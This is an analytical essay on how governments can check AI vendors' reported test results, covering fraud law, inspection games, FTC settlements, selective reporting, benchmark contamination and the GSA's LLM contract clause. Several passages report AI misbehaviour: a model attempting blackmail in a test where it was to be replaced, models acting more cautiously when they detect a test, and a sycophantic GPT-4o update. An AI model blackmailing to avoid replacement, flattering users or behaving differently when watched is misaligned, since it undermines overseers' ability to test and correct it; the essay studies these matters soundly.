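The probability in Becker's condition is the chance that the vendor has to pay, not just the chance that a false report is found. If checks and insiders expose 10% of faked tests but lawyers can prove only half of those cases, the chance of paying is 5%, and the penalty in the earlier example must exceed $40 million.

The government or the relator has to show that the company knew its statement was false, or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood was material. This is fairly easy to prove when the company signed a result for a test that never took place, particularly if employees discussed it in writing, as NextGen's allegedly did. The case is much weaker when a chatbot performs worse in use than in its safety report, because honest tests can also give different results, so the vendor can say, perhaps truthfully, that it believed the number it reported.

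A buyer can make materiality easier to prove by stating in the contract that payment depends on the test. But if an agency keeps paying after learning that a vendor skipped the test, it weakens its own case, because the vendor then has a good argument that the test was not material.

The government can also end a relator's case. On November 13, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit about the testing of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, which the government was buying. Brook Jackson had worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, which ran three of the trial sites. She reported her concerns about the trial to the Food and Drug Administration and lost her job the same day. Her suit alleged, among other things, that Pfizer had submitted fabricated or manipulated data.

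The government first declined to join the suit and later stepped in to end it. It argued that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden its agencies with requests for evidence. The court held that these reasons were enough to end the suit, so her allegations never went to trial. It also upheld the dismissal of her retaliation claim. The government may have been right about the merits, but it was in an uncomfortable position as both the alleged victim of the fraud and the main promoter of the product. A suit over an AI model's safety tests could similarly conflict with the plans of an agency that has built a public service around that model.

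### The constitutional challenge

Courts may yet abolish qui tam suits. In 2019 Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and related companies, alleging that they had reported false diagnoses to get more money from Medicare. A Florida district court dismissed the case in 2024, reasoning that someone who sues on the government's behalf is a federal officer, whom the president must appoint.

The Eleventh Circuit rejected that argument in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* on September 1, 2026. The court explained that an officer holds a continuing position, whereas a relator handles a single case, receives one payment if it succeeds, and cannot pass the role to someone else. It did not decide whether the president has too little control over relators or whether only the executive branch may enforce the law in this way, and sent both objections back to the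 district court.

Every federal appeals court that has considered the constitutionality of qui tam suits has upheld them, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. But three Supreme Court justices, Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett, expressed doubts in 2023, and two Fifth Circuit judges have since done the same. The Supreme Court declined to take up the issue in May 2026. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, another law firm's summary, lists two other pending appeals that raise it. One is Janssen's, which the Third Circuit has sent to mediation, and the other is before the Fifth Circuit.

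Morrison Foerster expects the question to reach the Supreme Court eventually. Jackson's defeat may help other relators there, because the government's power to end a suit is evidence that the president controls their suits. If the challengers win, the government could still bring its own cases, but insiders would lose their reward. In the earlier example, a buyer that could no longer count on the 6% chance of an insider's report would have to check 10% of contracts instead of about 4%.

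### When a check can be wrong

All these calculations assume that a check reveals the truth. Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection more generally as a problem of statistical testing, where the inspector must judge from imperfect evidence. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) studies cases in which an honest party can set off a false alarm. AI tests can also miss a vendor that cheats or wrongly flag an honest one.

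Suppose a check exposes 60% of cheats but also wrongly flags 10% of honest vendors, and every flagged vendor pays the $20 million penalty. An honest vendor is then only 50 percentage points less likely than a cheat to be penalized when checked, so the buyer has to check 20% of contracts instead of 10%. An honest vendor would lose an average of $400,000 per contract to false alarms, and would have to raise its price or stop bidding. When a check finds a mismatch, the buyer should therefore ask for the vendor's logs before accusing anyone.

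The smaller the gap between the two rates, the more checks the buyer needs, and if there is no gap, no amount of checking will deter cheating. Repeating a known test on a product built to pass it leaves almost no gap, as with eClinicalWorks' retest. Held-out questions can restore the gap.

The game also assumes that cheating carries a penalty. A developer that publishes only the best of ten runs may face none, and if the buyer then finds out, the developer loses only the advantage it hoped to gain. If the penalty *F* is zero, the formula *g*/(*g* + *F*) gives a checking rate of 100%. A contract that requires the developer to report every run changes this, because leaving out nine would then be a false statement.

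The game has one buyer, but many agencies may license the same AI model. If fifty agencies each stood to lose $10 million from a faked test, a single $500,000 check could avert $500 million in losses. If they shared the cost and acted as one buyer, the cheating rate would fall from 5% to 0.1%. If they acted separately, each would have a reason to wait for another to pay for the check.

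## Evidence on the accuracy of AI vendors' reported test results

How much checking an agency needs to do depends on how often AI vendors' figures are wrong or misleading, and in what way. Some figures are false, some are true but were chosen because they looked better than the vendor's other results, and some are accurate but come from tests of a different system from the one the agency will use.

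Regulators have challenged figures reported by at least three AI vendors: Evolv, IntelliVision and Pieces Technologies. All three cases ended in agreements. Evolv and IntelliVision neither admitted nor denied the claims against them, and Pieces denied them, so the regulators' accounts remain allegations.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use electromagnetic fields and AI to tell weapons from keys and laptops. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company in November 2024, school systems made up half of its business, and its scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states. Many of the buyers were public school districts. The largest district in Ohio signed a $3 million contract, and one in Rockford, Illinois, paid more than $2.5 million to equip five high schools, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false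 claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*.

The FTC alleged that Evolv had promised a scanner that would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings, be faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and cut labor costs by 70%. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. At that rate, a school with 1,000 students would have to search about 500 harmless students every morning, which is much of the manual searching the scanner was bought to avoid.

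Each sensitivity setting has its own detection rate and false-alarm rate. A seller could accurately quote the detection rate from a high setting and the false-alarm rate from a low one, but no school could get both at once. A buyer should therefore ask for both figures from the same test at the same setting.

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, a research center at the University of Southern Mississippi, also tested Evolv's scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, in 2021. In 2022, Evolv released a 25-page report of the test, in which the scanner did fairly well, but it did not release a longer, 52-page report. IPVM, a company that covers security technology, obtained the longer report that fall when someone sent it by mistake in response to a public records request. In that report, the scanner caught most guns, but it missed two micro-compact handguns on two attempts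 and detected only 58% of knives.

Evolv had advertised the test as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the FTC's complaint alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at its conferences, without telling customers any of this. If so, the claim of independence was false and the report was selective, even though every number in its 25 pages may have been accurate.

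Evolv replied that the FTC had not challenged the "core efficacy" of its products, only the way some past marketing described them. It also said it had always encouraged customers to run their own tests. That is good advice, but a school that tests a scanner for a week will learn a lot about how often it flags laptops and very little about how well it detects handguns, because students rarely bring them in.

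The court issued its order on December 5, 2024. Under the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may not make claims about detection, false alarms or test results without competent and reliable evidence. It also had to let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools could not cancel if they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or bought more after the first 45 days, presumably on the assumption that these customers knew what they were buying.

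No school got its money back under the order. Ferguson explains that the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC can't obtain money for past violations under the provision it used here, so the order covers only future payments. A court can award triple damages in a False Claims Act case, whereas the harshest consequence of this order for Evolv's old claims was that some customers could leave their contracts early. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that the company has kept growing, adding 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, some of them in education.

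### IntelliVision's face recognition

IntelliVision, a California company, sells face-recognition software that other firms build into their products. From late 2018 to early 2024 its website advertised software with "zero gender or racial bias", trained on millions of faces. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, it told trade customers that the software's accuracy was among the highest on the market.

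Anyone could have checked IntelliVision's claim of market-leading accuracy for free, because the standards agency NIST tests face-recognition algorithms that companies submit and publishes the results. IntelliVision submitted algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Their error rates differed by sex and region of birth, and in December 2023 none was among the 100 best at recognizing that two pictures show the same person. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision had no testing of its own to support its claims about bias or accuracy, and that the millions of faces it cited were variants of pictures of about 100,000 people.

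In this case, the government accused a vendor of something close to plain falsehood. The advertisements ran for years even though independent test results were public, and such results help only if buyers look them up.

The software went to manufacturers, system integrators and large end users. The complaint names no government buyer, and the FTC's examples were a home security system and a touch panel. The software is still a good example of an AI component, because an agency that buys a door-entry system may not know whose face recognition it uses, and so would not know which name to look for in NIST's results.

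The order against IntelliVision is stricter about testing than the one against Evolv. The FTC's *Decision and Order* lets the company claim accuracy or lack of bias only if it relies on objective testing by qualified people. The company must record the tests' dates and results, where the images came from and how many different people they show, along with any information that "calls into question or contradicts the results". It must also keep any other tests it holds that contradict a claim. The order lasts 20 years. The FTC, which made it final in January 2025, says each violation can cost up to $51,744.

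The FTC's order requires IntelliVision to keep bad test results, a safeguard buyers would want against selective reporting. The FTC can request these records, but the order gives customers no similar right. It also doesn't require the testing to be independent.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals an AI system that drafts summaries of patients' conditions and treatment. Such systems sometimes state things that are not in the patient's record, which the industry calls hallucination. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same threshold.

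After an investigation, the Texas Attorney General announced in September 2024 that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product, though it is unclear whether any of them was publicly owned.

Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and stands by the rate it reported. The company signed what Texas calls an assurance of voluntary compliance, paid nothing, and complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

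An outsider can't say who is right without the company's test data, but a buyer can use the size of the claim to work out what evidence to ask for. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors is below one in 100,000, someone has to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours of work, or about five years for one clinician. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by then, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, but that doesn't mean anyone had checked enough of them. If Pieces relied on errors that hospital staff happened to report, busy doctors may have left many unreported, and the true rate could be much higher without anyone having lied.

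The rate also depends on what counts as severe, and on whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or single facts. Under the agreement, Pieces must for five years explain in its advertising what any such measure means and how it calculated it, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). It can avoid the explanation by hiring an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. The audit looks like the weaker option, because Pieces would choose and pay the auditor, and readers would have to trust the auditor on a figure whose definition they might never see.

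### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The three settled cases concern fairly small companies, but in mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed two of the largest AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, over possible violations of consumer-protection law. The subpoenas, part of an inquiry that began over the summer, reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

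A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not establish that either company misreported anything. If the inquiry covers the companies' safety tests, it could let outsiders compare the results a developer had with the results it published, which they can rarely do.

### What vendors leave out of the GovAI FactSheet

Many vendors selling AI to American cities seem to report no test figures, whether deliberately or not, so they have published none that could be false.

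The GovAI Coalition is a group of more than 600 public bodies, mostly state and local governments, that share tools for buying AI. Its best-known tool is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions on what a product does, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

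Two of the researchers scored each form from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information). Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 forms scoring 3. On training data, 22 forms scored 1, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images" that did not say what the images showed. In 21 forms, vendors gave no performance results, though in 18 of these they mentioned a way of measuring performance.

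The figures that vendors did report were often of little use to buyers. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another, asked about performance, reported a 70% to 90% cut in the time it takes to write a report. That may well be true, and agencies would want to know it, but it doesn't show how many of the faster reports are wrong. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so nobody else could repeat them.

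Kuehnert and colleagues think the form fails because people want to use it for incompatible purposes. Agencies want evidence of quality. Vendors know that the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so they treat the form as an advertisement, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some officials read it as an advertisement too, and told the researchers they cared whether a product solved their problem, not how it worked. Both agencies and vendors also described using the form to start a working relationship and leaving the details for later.

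Vendors had other reasons for saying little. Under public records laws, whatever they tell an agency could reach a competitor. Many also build on a larger company's model and do not know what data it was trained on. The prime contractor in the hypothetical benefits case could not answer questions about the model's training data for this reason, even if it wanted to.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows why, in theory, gaps in reporting like these should not last. Suppose three vendors have products that are 95%, 85% and 60% accurate, and none publishes a figure. A buyer who knows only the average will assume each product is 80% accurate. The two better vendors therefore gain by publishing, and the buyer can then work out that the third product is 60% accurate. Because buyers will treat a missing figure as the worst result, every vendor except the worst has a reason to publish.

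The argument requires buyers to be suspicious when a vendor leaves out a result, vendors to know their own results, and the reported figures to be trustworthy. All three conditions are doubtful here. The coalition's review mostly checks forms for completeness, not accuracy. Some vendors may never have measured what they left blank. And a vendor gains nothing by reporting an honest 85% as long as a rival's claim of "high accuracy" counts for about as much.

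Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation and relying on audits, pilots and tests to judge quality. One of them, Ravit Dotan, goes further in TechBetter's *New research*, and expects vendors to disclose what an agency needs as the relationship grows. This may work for a small vendor that is nervous about a public form. But an agency has the most leverage before it signs, and the relationship is closest afterward, when leaving has become expensive. Good relationships also don't guarantee accurate reports, since Gujarat's factories had them with auditors who underreported their pollution.

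The sample is small, and the researchers worked closely with the coalition. The vendors also chose to fill in the form, so they were probably more open than those that didn't. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, not whether the disclosures were true.

### What the large developers disclose

Developers of the underlying models publish far more than the typical FactSheet vendor, though the amount varies widely by company. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, models and use. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall probably comes from changes to the indicators and the list of companies. The gap between companies is more informative than the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

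Vendors disclose even less about safety testing for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking travel or writing software with little supervision. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They found no published results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Many agents run on a few well-documented models, so a buyer could easily receive a long safety report on the model and nothing on the agent it is buying.

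Audits like these count missing test results but don't establish why they are missing. The company may have withheld a result because it was unfavorable or for commercial reasons, or it may not have run the test. An agency can at least ask the company which explanation applies.

### Selection, or the best of ten

When a vendor publishes a test score, the buyer would want to know how many other scores the vendor obtained. If a weak product has a 20% chance of passing a test on any one try, a vendor that makes ten attempts and reports only the best will report a pass 89% of the time.

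This weakens the evidence more than it appears to. Suppose half of the products on the market are strong, and a strong product passes a test on a single try 95% of the time.

| What the vendor reports | Chance that a weak product shows a pass | Chance that a strong product shows a pass | Share of passing products that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its only attempt | 20% | 95% | 83% |
| The best of 3 attempts | 49% | Almost 100% | 67% |
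| The best of 10 attempts | 89% | Almost 100% | 53% |

Before seeing any result, the buyer would have guessed 50%. A pass from the best of ten attempts raises that guess only to 53%, so the buyer learns almost nothing from the test, even though the vendor reported a real result.

The same ten attempts would be excellent evidence if the buyer saw all of them. A weak product would pass five or more only about 3% of the time, while a strong one almost always would. Repeating a test is good practice, and the harm comes from reporting one result and omitting the other nine. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. Repeated runs of one model on one set of questions tend to fail on the same questions, so the real effect is often smaller.

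The best-documented example in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few large developers could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

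Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck mattered. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models scored between them. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten different versions raised the top score by about 100 points.

The operators of the Arena called the simulation flawed and argued that the ranking is not unfair merely because one company submits more models than another. They are partly right. If the 27 versions really differ and Meta releases the best one, picking it is ordinary product development, and customers get a better model. The practice is misleading to the extent that the winning version was lucky or the company releases a different one. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which sells models that compete in the ranking, but the result of their test with identical copies does not depend on anyone's motives.

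Vendors can also select favorable results without repeating any tests. A developer does this when it runs 30 benchmarks and publishes only the 12 where it leads, and a FactSheet vendor does it when it answers a question about errors with a figure for time saved.

### Contamination

Even when a developer reports its only run in full, the score can be a poor measure of the model's ability because its training data included the answers, a problem called contamination. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where many test questions are available, often with their solutions.

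SWE-bench Verified, for a time the most quoted test of AI programming, has 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model is given a bug description and the code, and it passes if its fix gets the program through a set of automatic tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after having programmers remove unfair problems from an older collection. In February 2026 the company said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

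Memorized answers and faulty tests make each other's effects worse. If a model has memorized the answers to 20% of the problems and can solve 60% of the rest, it will score 68%, eight points above its real ability. Now suppose that some of the tests also reject correct fixes, for example because a function has a different name from the one the original programmer chose. A model that works out its own solution will fail these problems, while one that has memorized the original will pass. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can then reflect more memorization.

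Contamination usually happens without intent, when a developer collects training data from the web and the test is included. This is an honest error as long as the developer doesn't know about it, but advertising the score after finding out is dishonest. Deliberately training on the test would be worse, and closer to what eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its 16 drug codes. All of these produce the same score, so a buyer can't tell from the score alone which one happened.

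Testing models on new questions can reveal problems with their public scores. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 1,000 new problems to match a popular public set in style and difficulty. Some model families did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Because some developers' results held up well, contamination is not a reason to dismiss every public score.

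### Honest results about a different system

Even if a vendor runs a test once, uses new questions and publishes everything, the result describes only the configuration tested, which may not be the one the agency is buying.

The version of Llama 4 that reached second place in the Arena was one that Meta had tuned for conversation. Customers could download a different version, which the Arena later ranked 32nd. An agency that chose the model for its second-place rank would therefore have installed the lower-ranked version. Meta had labeled the high-scoring version as experimental, so it had not exactly lied, but the Arena's operators said Meta should have been clearer.

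Buyers and contractors also change the configuration. A prime contractor might train a model further on an agency's old letters to teach it the right tone. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found that further training on ordinary, harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. One OpenAI model went from answering about 5% of harmful requests to answering more than 30%. The models tested are now old, and the size of the effect has surely changed. But with an effect like this, the agency would have a much less safe chatbot than its records indicated, even though the developer's safety report was accurate and the contractor had done nothing that looked dangerous.

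Vendors can also change a model after an agency buys it, sometimes overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users quickly noticed that it flattered them and agreed with nearly everything. The company began withdrawing the update within days. A safety report from March would not have covered the version in use in the last week of April. Whether a vendor has to tell an agency about such a change depends on the contract.

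The hardest mismatch to deal with occurs when a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish between the two. A model that detects signs of a test, such as an oddly neat scenario or a request that no real person would make, may respond more cautiously than it would to a member of the public. This behavior can arise in training without anyone intending it, unlike the code Volkswagen's engineers wrote to recognize an emissions test, so the developer may fully believe the result it reports. A back-check will not reveal the problem if it uses the same artificial-looking questions.

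### Developers who publish bad results

If developers cared only about looking good, they would not publish figures that make them look bad, and some of them do.

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that two new models, o3 and o4-mini, gave false answers to 33% and 48% of questions on a test about public figures, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI was disclosing that its newer models were worse at something customers care about. The test was its own and not public, so no outsider could have run it and published the results first. This differs from the case of Danish taxpayers, who were honest about income that someone else had already reported.

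A month later Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one scenario. The testers had placed it in a fictional company and given it information that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The figure made headlines around the world, and the company could easily have predicted that it would.

OpenAI's account of the flattering update, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), is more useful to a buyer than either of these. Before release, the model had done well on the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off. The release process included no test for flattery. This is a clear case of honest error, in which a bad product did well on every test the developer ran. Outsiders know that the testers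 were overruled only because OpenAI disclosed it.

This doesn't show that the rest of these companies' figures are complete, because developers choose which results to disclose. Publishing a frightening result from an invented scenario may even help a company that wants to be known for its care about safety. It also loses the company few sales, because agencies buying software to sort benefit claims don't expect it to blackmail them. The disclosure of the 48% error rate is harder to explain this way. These examples also come from two of the richest developers, which have large testing teams and close scrutiny from journalists, while a ten-person company selling a permit chatbot to a county has neither.

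Purchasing rules can also penalize vendors for being candid. Suppose one bidder reports that its chatbot gets 12% of answers wrong and attaches the test, while another writes "high accuracy" and leaves the rest blank. An official who scores the bids on paper may well mark down the first because only that bid gives an error rate to object to. Vendors quickly learn to leave error rates out of later bids. The agency could prevent this by treating a missing figure as a failing one, which costs nothing and needs no expertise.

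## What procurement rules and AI laws now let governments check

Even if an agency treats a missing figure as a failing one, it has to trust the figures it does receive unless a law or contract lets it check them. By December 2026, several laws and contracts allowed such checks, to very different degrees. A buyer would want to know what each one requires the vendor to report, whether officials may run their own tests, what happens if a report is false, and whether the law protects an employee who reveals that it is false.

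A contract clause written by the General Services Administration (GSA) gives American agencies their broadest right to test. It covers large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and has been mandatory in new GSA contracts for them since October 19, 2026.

### What the GSA clause gives a buyer

GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its own purchasing regulations, which let it act before formal rulemaking. The clause stays in place until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may add it to older contracts but don't have to.

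According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent, a document tool with AI features or a similar product, provided that an LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It does not apply if the contractor uses the LLM only internally. It would cover the disability-benefits chatbot in the earlier example. It would also cover the chatbot that GSA's building-maintenance vendor added without being asked, if staff used it and it counted as a material feature. It would not cover Evolv's scanners, IntelliVision's face recognition or Michigan's fraud-detection software, because none of them is a language model.

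*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that a vendor must provide documentation on request, including its methods of testing for bias. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required only "existing commercial documentation", such as the summaries that developers publish with their models, along with known limitations and performance figures. The vendor still chooses what to include in documents like these, so if the developer published only the best of ten test runs, the agency won't see the other nine.

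The government can also run automated assessments of the LLM for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that these tests apply to the system as the vendor deployed and configured it for government users. The agency in the benefits example could therefore test the finished chatbot, with its filter, instructions and database, instead of relying on the 98% result from the bare model.

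The March draft classed the government's test questions as government data. The vendor could not train on them, and the government did not have to disclose them. Under such terms, an agency can keep its questions out of the vendor's training data even though they pass through the vendor's servers, as long as the vendor honors the contract. The March draft also said that the contractor "must provide" tools for running the tests on the live system, but the final clause requires only the contractor's best efforts.

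For AI agents, the vendor must supply a summary of recorded actions, the sources the system retrieved and the models it used, as far as the system records them. Zava notes that this does not count as a faithful account of the model's reasoning under the clause. The summary could still help an agency find out why a test failed.

### Notices, subcontractors and suspension

The contractor has seven calendar days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes the answers worse or less truthful. The notice must describe the change and its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it, and any negative effects the vendor found.

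The seven days begin when the contractor identifies the problem, so a contractor that never compares the new version with the old has nothing to report. Like the MORSECORP settlement, this rule gives contractors a reason not to look for problems. Seven days is also long compared with how quickly a chatbot can change. OpenAI began withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o too flattering within days of releasing it, so a notice about the update could have arrived after the withdrawal had begun.

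Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency try the new one alongside the old. The trial has to last at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If another company retires a model it makes, the contractor only has to tell the agency within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. The prime contractor in the benefits example licenses its model from a developer, so this weaker rule would apply to the change most likely to invalidate its safety tests.

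A contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. The June draft would have required a notice for any known violation by any company in the supply chain, according to *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). The narrower rule spares agencies many trivial notices, but the contractor is the first to decide whether a violation is material.

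Subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the LLM must accept the clause too. To demonstrate compliance, the prime contractor relies on those contract terms, the subcontractors' attestations and records of its own vetting. Like the signed certificates that shipyards had for Bradken's steel, these documents don't prove that the product meets requirements. The contractor could probably produce all of them without testing any component.

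The government's strongest remedy is to suspend use of the LLM, which it may do at any time. It doesn't need to prove fraud, so it can act even when a product is merely worse than an honest report suggested. If the government ends the contract for cause, the contractor can owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order. An agency may still hesitate to suspend a chatbot that thousands of claimants use, especially if it has already closed the phone line the chatbot replaced.

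GSA's March draft set no specific penalty for a false test report and did not mention whistleblowers, which left both to general federal law. The False Claims Act penalizes false claims and forbids retaliation against people who try to stop them. A separate statute bars federal contractors and subcontractors from punishing employees who tell certain officials or managers about a violation of law related to the contract or a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

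An engineer at a model developer might not know whether that statute applies, because the developer may have no contract with the government and may not consider itself a subcontractor. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI companies' employees more directly, whether or not their employer sells to the government.

### How the clause changed between March and October

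Industry immediately criticized the March draft for its breadth, among other things, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA took comments until April 3 but said it would not formally respond to them. In June, it published a heavily revised draft in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until August 3. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares these two drafts. The table adds the final version.

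| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | All AI systems | LLMs that process government data, except in common commercial products or when incidental | Products with an LLM as a material feature, including document tools |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for them | Separate duties for four roles, such as developer and operator | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
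| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractor must maximize use of US-controlled LLMs | Foreign-control terms need not extend to fully open models |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Removal costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap, with the percentage left blank | Cap of 25% of the affected order |
| Political content | Neutrality, with diversity programs as an example of dogma | Neutrality, without that example | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |

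*Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the June draft drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, which sells software that can run other companies' models, objected to being held responsible for models it doesn't control and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. On behalf of companies that sell to the government, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement similarly objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that contractors would have to certify facts that model developers typically don't share with them, such as whether a developer had configured the model to satisfy a foreign law. The coalition wanted contractors to be exempt from liability whenever they failed because a developer refused to cooperate.

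The contractors are right that they can't report what they don't know. But the exemption would often have left nobody answerable to the government, because the developer may have no contract with the government and the contractor could blame the developer. The contractor could also have chosen a model whose developer was willing to answer questions. Under the final clause, the prime contractor stays responsible for implementing the requirements but need only use its "best efforts" to vet AI subcontractors, and how much vetting that means is open to argument.

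Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can download and run it. The June draft would have put duties on these developers even if they never saw any government data, and Nvidia argued that this would exclude their models from federal contracts. GSA largely accepted this argument and tied subcontractors' duties to the handling of government data. A contractor that uses one of these models therefore has no developer to demand answers from, but it can keep the exact version it tested and repeat any test on it.

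The final clause also drops most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", which comes from a July 2025 executive order against ideological bias in AI that the government buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said the changes reflect how unworkable the requirement is. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could call anything they dislike "ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks the final clause leaves less room for political misuse than the drafts did, but still leaves some.

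Keeping tests secret makes this concern harder to settle, because secrecy could hide a slant. The June draft offered a partial safeguard by requiring the government to disclose enough about its reasons for a termination for the contractor to understand and fix the problem. An agency could also publish its method and a few sample questions while keeping the rest secret.

The Professional Services Council, which also represents contractors, welcomed several of the June changes but wanted a phased timetable (PSC, 2026). GSA released the final text about three weeks before it became mandatory. During the comment period, companies had warned that they might have to sell to the government outside GSA's contracts. If many do, agencies that buy from them will need to negotiate their own right to test.

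### Vendor documents and voluntary federal tests

The White House budget office's April 2025 memo on agencies' use of AI requires agencies to test a system before deployment if it has a major effect on people's rights or safety, for example by deciding who gets benefits. An agency that can't see the model or its data must test another way, such as by querying the service and observing the answers. It may also give test data to the vendor and get the results back, but then the vendor runs the test and sees the questions first.

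The Office of Management and Budget's December 2025 memo covers LLMs and implements the executive order on ideological bias. Agencies must at least request the vendor's acceptable-use policy and the model, system or data cards that summarize the product, according to *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors*. Critics object that the memo accepts vendors' evaluations of themselves. The criticism is fair because developers already publish these kinds of documents, with the same gaps.

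The memo's defenders could reply that no agreed test of political neutrality exists, so an outside laboratory might not do much better. That reply is weaker for truthfulness, which an agency can test with questions that have known answers. The memo directs agencies and does not itself penalize vendors, so the consequences of a false document, and the protection of anyone who reports that it is false, depend on the contract and on general law.

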